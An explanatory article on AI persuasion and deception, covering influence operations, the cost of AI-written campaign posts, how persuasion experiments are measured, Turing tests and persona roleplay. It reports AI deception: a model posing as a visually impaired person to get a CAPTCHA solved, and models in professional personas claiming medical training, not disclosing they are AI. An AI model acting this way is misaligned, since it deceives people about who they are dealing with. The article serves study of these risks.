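# Persuasion and deception at scale by language models

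## What persuasion, deception and influence campaigns are

Persuasion by language models is the use of AI-written text to change what people believe or do. It can be open and honest, as when someone asks a chatbot for the best case against their own opinion. It can also serve a party that wants to influence many people at once while staying hidden.

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes replies by making that prediction repeatedly. The text it receives is called the prompt, and part of it may be hidden from the person chatting, because whoever deploys the model can place instructions before every conversation. After the bulk of training, the developer trains the model further to shape its behavior, including how politely it answers, which requests it refuses and whether it discloses that it is an AI. This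 stage is called post-training. Both the prompt and post-training matter when judging a test of persuasion. The same model may argue weakly under one prompt and relentlessly under another, so each result applies to a model together with its instructions.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line, and Ana wants her neighbour Ben to vote yes. If she shows him the projected costs and the passenger numbers from a similar town, that is rational persuasion. If she warns him that everyone on their street will think less of him for voting no, that is manipulation, even if the warning is true. If she tells him that the tram will stop outside his house, knowing that it won't, that is deception, because she is trying to make him believe something false.

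The terms here follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion is excluded because a serious threat leaves no real choice. Persuasion includes rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is a kind of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

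Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the same distinction more plainly: persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that inspection. Simon uses "persuasion" only for the honest kind, so the word's meaning can differ between studies. Experimenters mostly need the wider sense, which includes manipulation, because a questionnaire records that someone's view changed but not why.

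Philosophers have found "getting round the inspection" hard to define. If it means influence that people don't notice, then Ana's warning about the neighbours is not manipulation, since Ben can see what she is doing, and neither are nagging and guilt trips. If it means any influence that works on feeling instead of reason, the definition is too broad. It would include graphic anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for a job interview, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that few people would call manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues address the first problem with the philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason and manipulation that counters it, by stirring an emotion that the person is aware of but that pulls against their better judgement. Peer pressure then counts as manipulation.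 The second problem remains, and no existing definition classifies every case correctly.

Real attempts at influence also mix honest argument with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. If the client starts running, it is unclear which of the two caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count how often a model uses particular manipulative tactics and separately measure whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused the change.

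### True arguments from false people

A message can deceive without containing anything false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a standard example. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition Mary has not lied, because she believes what she said, and a fact-checker would find no error in it. She has still tried to mislead John. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

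A false identity can also deceive, even when every claim in the message is true. Suppose Ben reads a post about trams that is signed by a shopkeeper in the next town but was written by an employee of the company that builds the trams. Every figure in it is correct. Ben has learned nothing false about trams, but he is wrong about who wrote the post and why, and that affects how he reads the figures. If he had known, he might have asked which figures were missing. If the same employee signs forty such posts with forty names, Ben also mistakes one person's opinion for the opinions of forty people.

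How much a false identity matters depends on the argument. Readers can check each step of a geometry proof, whoever wrote it. With political arguments, they usually have to trust that the writer has chosen the evidence fairly, and a false name undermines that trust even when the evidence itself is sound. El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresented identity as a form of deception, and they place deception among the mechanisms most likely to do harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate recent case, in which a supposed institute filled its website with real scholarship copied from elsewhere. Some of it was credited to the wrong people, including a paper on migration that appeared under the name of a professor of food science.

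Checking a model's claims for accuracy is useful, but it cannot settle whether a message deceives, because that also depends on what the recipient believed about the author.

### Influence campaigns when people wrote everything

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to sway opinion. Many are ordinary, such as a health ministry's posters or a party's leaflets. A campaign is deceptive when it hides who is behind it or what they want. Specialists usually speak of "influence operations", which *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions. This definition applies whether the message is true or false, and whether the sender is a foreign government or a local politician.

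Influence campaigns may try to change minds, rouse people who already agree, or crowd out an unwelcome story with other material. A campaign of distraction can succeed without persuading anyone, so an experiment on persuasion can't measure its success.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, is an example of the staff and money an influence campaign could require before language models. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, in *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), alleged that the company employed hundreds of people, with departments including graphics, data analysis and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty employees were assigned to the American audience. By September, the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, though this also paid for work aimed at audiences in Russia and elsewhere. Employees called "specialists" posted as invented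 Americans, working day and night shifts to match American time zones. They ran pages with names like Secured Borders, Blacktivist and United Muslims of America, and by 2016 many of the company's groups had hundreds of thousands of followers. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2019) later described the campaign as an attempt to deceive tens of millions of social media users.

There is much less evidence about the agency's effect than about its effort. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, noted that the indictment did not allege that the scheme altered the 2016 election. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study that compared Twitter users who had interacted with the agency's accounts with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes in late 2017.

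Relying on human writers also left traces. Foreign writers misuse idioms, repeat grammatical errors, or type a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. Writers short of time post the same text from many accounts, and Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often uncovered campaigns by finding these copies.

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early test of whether a machine could take over some of the writing in disinformation campaigns. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model six tasks common in such campaigns and found that it excelled at producing varied short messages on a single theme. In a survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. Because people chose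 the messages, the result reflects the combined work of humans and a machine, and the researchers concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in such an operation.

### The abilities that studies test

A specialist in St Petersburg did several jobs at one desk. Later research on language models mostly takes those jobs apart.

Playing a persona means writing as a specified person or type of person, real or invented, and keeping it up. Researchers study whether people take the model for a human and whether it discloses that it is an AI. A model could do this very well without persuading anyone of anything. The best-known early example, recounted by El-Sayed and colleagues, is a test reported by OpenAI in which a model posed as a visually impaired human to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

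Writing an argument is a different skill. The recipient reads a static message, such as a post or an opinion piece, and cannot reply, so the writer has to anticipate objections.

In a persuasive conversation, the recipient can object, and the model can reply to that objection instead of an imagined one. El-Sayed and colleagues see two new risks here. A manipulative strategy can adjust to the person in real time, and a long exchange can shift someone in steps too small to notice. The Internet Research Agency also held conversations, but each one took up an employee's time. According to the indictment, staff posing as Americans talked to a member of a grassroots group in Texas, who advised them to concentrate on "purple" states.

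Tailoring means fitting the argument to facts about one recipient, such as age, party or stated reasons, and it can be used in either a static message or a conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of urging someone to take the train by mentioning its speed if they are in a hurry, or its emissions if they worry about the climate. Because both reasons are true and open to inspection, they rate personalisation as a low risk in itself. The risk is greater when personalisation is combined with manipulative techniques. For example, people prone to anxiety are easier targets for fearmongering, and a manipulator could use tailoring to find which fear would work on them.

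A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If participants in a conversation experiment know they are talking to an AI, the experiment doesn't test how well the model can impersonate a person. Similarly, a study of leaflets can't show how the same model handles an angry reply. Even a model with all of these abilities would need accounts, a way to distribute its text and an audience that sees it, so showing that a campaign would succeed takes separate evidence.

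### What "at scale" adds

A skilled person can do everything described so far. What a model changes is how much of it one operator can afford.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives rough estimates of the cost of writing posts for influence campaigns. Press reports suggested that Russian operations had paid writers between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour, with one operation requiring 200 comments a shift. That gives a cost per post of between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. At the time, a short post from a large commercial model cost between 0.06 and 0.24 cents.

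Most operators would not publish such text unread, however, and readers want wages. In Musser's analysis a model plus a human reviewer is cheaper than a human writer when

(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and α is how many times faster a person can produce and review a draft with the model than write a post from scratch. The model's cost per draft is c, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. If w/L is the average of 44 cents, α is five and c is one cent, a reviewed draft costs just under 10 cents. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents, less than half the human price. If only a quarter are usable, it costs about 39 cents, and there is little saving left. In Musser's simulations, the break-even point is likewise at roughly a quarter of drafts usable, and the greatest saving is around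 70%.

These are 2023 prices. In the worked example, the reviewer's wages make up about nine-tenths of the cost, so models reliable enough to run without a reviewer would reduce it far more than cheaper models would.

Language models are fast and fluent as well as cheap. Even with GPT-3, CSET's researchers needed only minutes to write credible messages aimed at particular groups. A model can also write in a language its operator speaks badly, and it words each post differently, so the posts lack the odd idioms and pasted duplicates that gave older campaigns away. The operators in OpenAI's 2026 case wrote their prompts in Russian and received posts in English and German.

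Perhaps the largest change is that a model can carry on as many serious arguments at once as its operator will pay for, while an employee can manage only a limited number. These arguments can also run without anyone reading them, and El-Sayed and colleagues give this lack of human review as one reason for precaution.

Cheap text does not necessarily make persuasion cheap, though. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 using traditional campaign methods. That is a saving of a quarter to a half, whereas by Musser's figures unreviewed writing had become more than a hundred times cheaper. The smaller saving is about what one would expect if most of the money is spent on getting people to listen.

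## How to measure whether a model has persuaded anyone

An estimate such as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter depends on knowing how often a conversation changes someone's view, and nobody can observe that directly. If Ben supports the tram more after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have convinced him. He may also have remembered something while typing, or picked a slightly different number the second time. Researchers therefore choose issues, record people's views, randomly assign people to a persuasion group or a control group, deliver the message or conversation, and ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

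### Issues and prior views

A study of one issue is cheap and easy to interpret, but its result may not apply to other issues. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used eight real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, so they could check whether a result depended on any one petition. In one test, people who had talked to a persuasive AI clicked a button more often to raise money for the petition's sponsor. That increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

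In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) began with ten policy positions from opinion polls and later used 697. They chose the first ten for their moderate public support, because a position that already averages 95 out of 100 leaves a model only five points to gain. They also balanced left-wing and right-wing positions. Using hundreds of issues gives a good average for politics in general but little information about any single issue.

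The choice of issues also affects how persuasive a model appears. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests whether warnings weaken persuasion, using issues on which earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive. This makes sense because the test requires some persuasion for the warnings to weaken. But it also means the chats were probably more persuasive than they would be on a typical issue.

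The next choice is whether to ask for people's views beforehand. People who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, tried to limit this by asking a single question on the main topic and hiding it among questions on social media and climate change. Asking only afterwards would remove the problem, but Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that asking beforehand greatly improved precision without biasing the results. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) partly replicated that work with 13,163 people and recommends asking both before and after in most cases.

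The way a study first asks about a belief can also distort its measure of persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A model condensed each answer into a statement, which the person rated from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued against it. Writing out their reasons might have unsettled people before the first rating, or they might have given up one piece of evidence quoted in the statement but kept the theory. The researchers tested both possibilities, and neither accounts for the result. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, by 10.3 when people gave their first rating before elaborating on their reasons, and by 13.3 when the statement left out their evidence.

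### Random assignment and the control group

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The study of Twitter users who had interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts did not use random assignment, and people who interact with such accounts may already differ from people who don't.

Participants either read a static message or have a conversation with the model. A static message is easier to control. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, participants had to spend at least 45 seconds on the text. In a conversation, each person sees a different text, so researchers hold the prompt and the exact version of the model constant instead. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could stop after two turns, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

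The simplest control group receives nothing between the two sets of questions, but then the treatment group also differs in having spent several minutes reading or chatting. A neutral text or an unrelated video, such as the one in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), fills that time. A neutral chat also gives both groups the experience of talking to an AI. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked to the chatbot about travel. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the control group recorded their own views aloud without any AI, which separates the model's influence from the effect of thinking about the question.

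A control group is especially important when a study admits only people with strong views. Costello and colleagues kept only participants who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have given an unusually high rating that day and would have given a lower one the second time regardless of what happened in between, an effect called regression to the mean. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the AI's counterarguments and by 1.4 points after a chat on an unrelated subject, such as cats versus dogs. Regression to the mean could therefore explain only a small part of the 14.6-point fall.

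Some studies compare the model with a human persuader instead of a neutral control. This shows whether the model does better than a person, but a tie could mean that both persuaded strongly or that neither persuaded anyone. The near-zero average difference between models and humans in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) therefore doesn't show how much either persuades. To answer both questions, a study needs a human persuader and a neutral control.

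### What to ask afterwards

Most studies measure persuasion by repeating an attitude question. An attitude scale is easy to administer and detects small changes, but participants can move a slider without committing to anything. An observed action is harder to dismiss. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as signers only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and completed the signature. But signing is all-or-nothing, so it misses smaller changes, and people can take few political actions within an online survey.

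Daniel O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that messages that changed attitudes more also tended to change behaviour more, which supports the use of attitude scales. The petition experiments did not find this pattern in AI conversations, so ranking models or prompts by how much they change attitudes may not show which ones change behaviour most.

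Different measures of belief can give different results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured whether people switched sides, how far their views shifted and how influenced they felt. Highly confident AI messages shifted people's views further and made them feel more influenced, but did not significantly increase switching.

A third option is to ask people how persuasive a message is. Ratings are quick to collect, need no record of prior views, and let researchers compare many drafts, but they are a poor substitute for measuring changes in opinion. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants rated replies to vaccine-sceptical posts on eight scales, such as "convincing/not convincing" and "logical/illogical". The average was 6 out of 7, but none of the scales measures whether a reader's opinion of vaccines would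 change.

Ratings may be a poor guide to which of two messages changes more minds. When researchers compared ratings with measured effects for 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of pairs, which is not clearly better than chance. Researchers sometimes defend ratings on the grounds that people who rate a message highly also tend to change their views more. But that correlation could arise because some people rate generously and are easily moved by any message, even if the higher-rated message changed fewer minds. If a study's outcome question is about the message and not the issue, the study has measured people's impressions of the message.

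### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a town recruits 1,000 residents and randomly assigns 500 to talk to a chatbot that argues for a tram line and 500 to talk to the same chatbot about holidays. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100. The first group averages 62 and the second 54. The standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 25 in both groups. These numbers are invented.

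The persuasive effect is 62 − 54 = 8 percentage points (pp). Chance differences between the groups make this figure uncertain. Its standard error, the usual size of such chance variation, is

25 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.58 pp

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 4.9 to 11.1 percentage points. If the town repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

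Asking people for their views beforehand can narrow the interval. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. With the same 8 pp effect, the interval would run from about 6.1 to 9.9 pp. Without the first answer, the study would need almost three times as many residents to get that precision.

Now suppose that 340 people in the tram group and 280 in the holiday group end above 50, and count those people as supporters. The same experiment then has at least four accurate summaries:

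| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference on the scale | 62 − 54 | 8 pp |
| Standardised difference | 8 ÷ 25 | 0.32 standard deviations |
| Difference in the share of supporters | 68% − 56% | 12 pp |
| Odds ratio | (340 ÷ 160) ÷ (280 ÷ 220) | 1.67 |

The odds are the number of supporters divided by the number of non-supporters. An odds ratio of 1.67 means 67% higher odds, which sounds far more impressive than a rise of 8 percentage points. It does not mean 67% more supporters, because the number of supporters rose by only 21%. The same caution applies to the 81.2% higher odds that *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* quotes from a study of debates with GPT-4.

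These units can't be converted into one another without further information. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a handbook for medical reviewers, Higgins, Li and Deeks separate difference measures from ratio measures. A ratio doesn't show the starting level. An odds ratio of 1.67 takes support from 56% to 68%, but it would take support from 2% to only about 3.3%. "Percentage points" is ambiguous because it can mean steps on an attitude scale or a share of people, as in the 19.7 percentage point rise in petition signing in one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The two kinds of point are not equivalent.

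The size of an effect in standard deviations depends on who took part in the study. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone whose initial rating was below 50, which narrowed the spread of ratings before the conversation. The standard deviation was 15.6 before it and 24.6 after. The drop of 10.9 points is therefore 0.70 standard deviations using the initial spread and 0.44 using the final one. They divided by the average of the two and reported 0.54. Hölbling and colleagues had to convert all results to standardised differences to combine studies. This put the results in a common unit, even though some studies had measured compliance, some attitudes, and one only the perceived effectiveness of the messages.

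### Three ways a result can mislead

Participants who realise that a study is about persuasive chatbots might report a changed view just to be helpful. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this kind of behaviour by repeating five established political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. They told some participants what the researchers expected to find, and this did not change the experiments' measured effects. Even paying people to give the expected answers made no detectable difference on average, though it did in some cases.

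Those experiments did not involve chatbots, but Costello and colleagues used one. Belief fell by 9.1 points when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 10.9 points in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, with 1,500 participants, disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. So people who know the aim may resist it rather than help the researcher. Still, knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade you is slightly different from knowing that a researcher hopes it succeeds. A reader can check what each group was told, and whether the outcome includes something people are unlikely to do as a favour, such as signing a real petition in their own name.

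Unequal dropout can undo the random assignment. In the tram example, suppose 50 of the 500 people assigned to the tram conversation quit in annoyance, and the average of 62 came from the 450 who stayed. If the quitters would have averaged 30, the full group's average would be 58.8 and the true effect 4.8 pp instead of 8. Readers can spot this by comparing how many people were assigned to each group with how many were analysed. A single dropout figure for the whole study is not enough, because it can hide a difference between the groups.

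In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people left the persuasive dialogue, 2.4% left the unrelated chat, and 0.8% left a version with a single message. When the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat. Even if the 18 people who left the dialogue had each raised their belief by 20 points, about the most the scale allows from a starting average near 80, the group's average drop would have been 12.8 points instead of 14.6. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where dropout was between 1.7% and 3.5% and somewhat uneven, the main results also held when the researchers filled in the original views of people who left.

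The last error is to conclude that two models differ because only one has a statistically significant effect. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers and groups like those in the tram example, that model A has an effect of 4 pp (interval 0.9 to 7.1) and model B an effect of 2.5 pp (interval −0.6 to 5.6). Only A's effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 1.5 pp, with an interval from −1.6 to 4.6, so B could even be more persuasive than A.

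Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern's *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) made well known the error of assuming that two results differ significantly because only one of them is significant. Gelman's later post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how large the gap between the two p-values can look. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. Most researchers would call 0.005 strong evidence and 0.2 no evidence. If two identical experiments produced those values, their estimates would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, well short of the usual significance threshold of about 2.

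Showing that one condition persuades more than another requires a direct test between them. Costello and colleagues compared their standard AI with a version told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Both significantly reduced belief, but the version without facts reduced it by 3.8 points, and the standard version by about 7 points more. A direct test can also miss a real difference. Several other changes to the conversation made no detectable difference, but each test could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect.

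### Is short-term attitude change persuasion?

Even a perfectly run experiment of this kind can be criticised for measuring the wrong thing. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that the field has reduced persuasion to a short-term change of attitude in one person after one stimulus. They point out that communication researchers treat persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and includes behaviour, lasting changes in belief and changes in how people look for information. They write about AI that corrects false beliefs, but most of their argument applies equally to AI that spreads them.

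Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised experiments are good at establishing cause, but object that an average conceals how people understood the exchange. Some participants may see a chatbot as a neutral expert, while others may think it speaks for its makers. Wardle and colleagues studied transcripts from an earlier experiment by Costello's team, in which a chatbot called DebunkBot argued with believers in conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible, and one was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". The researchers worry that such people may leave with their beliefs strengthened.

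*Just the Facts* is the experimenters' best reply. It uses random assignment to study the process of persuasion. Announcing the AI's aim had no detectable effect, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate, which suggests that persuasion didn't depend heavily on the AI seeming neutral or on a friendly atmosphere. A single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, so most of the effect didn't need a back-and-forth. Only removing facts and arguments made a large difference, but that test didn't perfectly isolate their effect, because the AI told many more stories when it could not use evidence.

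Costello and colleagues also pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, added about 2 points to the effect. This supports Wardle and colleagues' view that people's ideas about the communicator matter. But the effect was still 10.7 points among people with low trust, so deference to a trusted machine cannot be the whole explanation.

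The reply is weaker on whether the effect lasts, since *Just the Facts* measured belief immediately after the conversation. However, in one of the 2025 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues still found 36% to 42% of the original effect a month later, and the petition experiments measured action. Whether some people harden their views is a separate question. Average belief can fall even if a minority moves the other way, and an angry transcript is evidence of resistance but not of stronger belief. To find out, researchers would have to check whether more people moved towards the conspiracy theory after the persuasive dialogue than after the unrelated chat.

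## Testing whether a model can pass as a person

The person who was sick of talking to wires and electrical impulses knew they were talking to a machine, but a deceptive campaign usually depends on people not knowing this. A model's attempt to pass as a person is usually called "roleplay", a word that covers several different abilities.

Suppose Ben is chatting online with a language model that poses as Marta, who says she drove trams for thirty years. Whether Ben believes Marta is human is a separate question from whether a real tram driver would find her convincing as a tram driver, and from whether the model would admit to being an AI if Ben asked. The model could fool Ben for weeks, seem like a stereotype to any real driver, and still say it is an AI the first time somebody asks.

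### Do people take the model for a human?

Researchers test this with versions of a game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used the simplest version, in which each judge has a single partner, and limited conversations to five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Judges who know that a machine may be present also suspect real people, so a model's score should be compared with the score real people get. GPT-4 came close to that score but did not reach it.

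*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online version of the Turing test, played by more than 1.5 million people in two-minute chats. Players identified bots correctly 60% of the time.

In the three-party version, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and picks which one is human, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. Jones and Bergen ran this version with newer models in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Llama-3.1-405B in 56%. Both models had been instructed to play a particular persona, and their performance dropped sharply without those instructions. A poor score under default settings may therefore only mean that nobody tried to make the model sound human.

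The 73% is also odd because perfect imitation would give 50%. A higher score means that the model fits the judges' idea of a human better than the human does. A replication in Finland shows one way in which that idea is wrong.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected their model to fail because models have probably seen far less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They also removed most of their own skill from the test by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game and letting it write its own persona instructions. Of 36 judges, 17 were right in the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right, and the most common clue was colloquial wording, which judges took as a sign of a human. Judges did somewhat better when they relied on the partner's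 memories and tastes, or on the known weaknesses of language models.

This was a small experiment. The judges scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, calculated as correct minus incorrect verdicts, divided by all verdicts. The 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges who were right two times in three would score about 0.33, which is inside that interval, so the finding of "no better than chance" doesn't rule out a fair amount of skill.

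Success in text does not carry over to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, judges took the best system for a human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers. The systems included GPT-4o and others that are now old, and the gap has probably shrunk since. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI agents, but only some of the tests involved conversation.

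Judges in a Turing test know that a machine is taking part. The targets of a campaign usually get no such warning, which makes it easier for a model to pass as a person outside the laboratory. But the test is easier in other respects, because the model has to keep up its act for only five minutes and the judges don't try to verify its persona's background, such as whether a supposed tram driver has ever driven a tram.

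### Does it sound like a particular kind of person?

Campaigns usually need a model to pass as a specific kind of person, such as a Republican voter or an invented journalist, rather than as a generic human. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a role makes a message more persuasive.

GPT-4 wrote short messages for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. In some conditions it wrote with the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming a party, and in others it was given no role to play. Eight political consultants also wrote messages. The 4,955 participants, about half from each party, read one message on each issue,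 except for a control group that read none. All of them then answered questions about their support for each claim.

Giving GPT-4 a partisan role added little to its persuasiveness. When it wrote as a member of the reader's party, its arguments for the claims moved readers 1.2 percentage points more than its arguments without a role, and its arguments against the claims moved them 1.3 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant. Writing as a member of the reader's party was more persuasive than writing as a member of a different party in two cases, when GPT-4 argued that elections are rigged (by 4.3 points) and when it argued against vaccine mandates (by 3.7 points).

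GPT-4 did better against the professionals. Without a role, it beat the consultants by 3.0 pp when arguing for the claims and by 2.4 pp when arguing against them. Nearly all of the advantage came from right-leaning messages. The role-playing GPT-4 led by 6.7 pp on rigged elections, for example, but had no significant lead on left-leaning messages. All of the consultants were Democrats. They don't seem to have put less effort into their right-leaning messages, which were about as long as their others, but they may be worse at arguing for things they oppose. They may also seldom write in this format, and they normally have weeks to work and colleagues to help.

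Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the role had little effect because GPT-4 may have written stereotypes. Post-training can push a model towards the most common opinion in a group, so simulated Republicans all sound alike, and real Republicans may find them off-putting. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. This is weak evidence of a bad imitation, because GPT-4 had instructions to leave out party cues, and half of the role-played messages argued against the party's usual position, as when a Democrat claims that elections are rigged. A real campaign could include party cues, which earlier research has found persuasive, so the experiment may understate what a role can add.

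There is better evidence that simulated people miss what is individual about real ones. Researchers have built "digital twins" by giving a model more than 500 of a person's survey answers and asking it to respond as that person would. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which the twins' answers correlated only weakly with the real person's (r = 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation). That was only modestly better than a model given no personal data. A model can describe a group roughly correctly while predicting its individual members poorly. This may not matter for a single post, but an operator who invents forty shopkeepers could find that they are all nearly the same.

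How convincing a persona is also depends on the reader. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Wellyanto and colleagues cite research in which imitations of a real person were far more convincing to strangers than to the person's acquaintances.

One experiment tested whether a model could pass as a particular researcher to people who knew that researcher. The system drew on ten years of the researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system works.

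Most readers may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a static message. In the partisan experiment, participants chose the likely author of what they had read from eight options. About 22% of those who had read GPT-4's messages chose "an AI language model", compared with 25% of those who had read only the consultants' messages, so readers suspected AI about as often when people had written the messages. In a similar study early in 2023, only 5% had chosen AI as the author of AI messages.

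### Does it keep up the pretence when asked?

Ben could ask Marta what she is. Several audits have measured how often models disclose that they are AIs when asked, and the rates range from almost never to almost always.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered four questions about the basis and limits of its expertise while playing a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner and a classical musician. It also answered them as an ordinary AI assistant and with no persona. The models acknowledged being an AI in over 99% of answers without a professional persona, but in 36.2% with one. Some instead described attending medical school and spending years in surgical residency. Disclosure was lowest for the neurosurgeon (24.0%) and highest for the financial advisor (60.1%).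 Individual models averaged between 2.8% and 74.2%, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its disclosure rate.

None of the four questions was "Are you an AI?", so this audit measures whether a model volunteers that it is one. Diep also showed that models could disclose this even when they didn't. When the neurosurgeon persona's instructions included permission to answer honestly about its true nature, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%.

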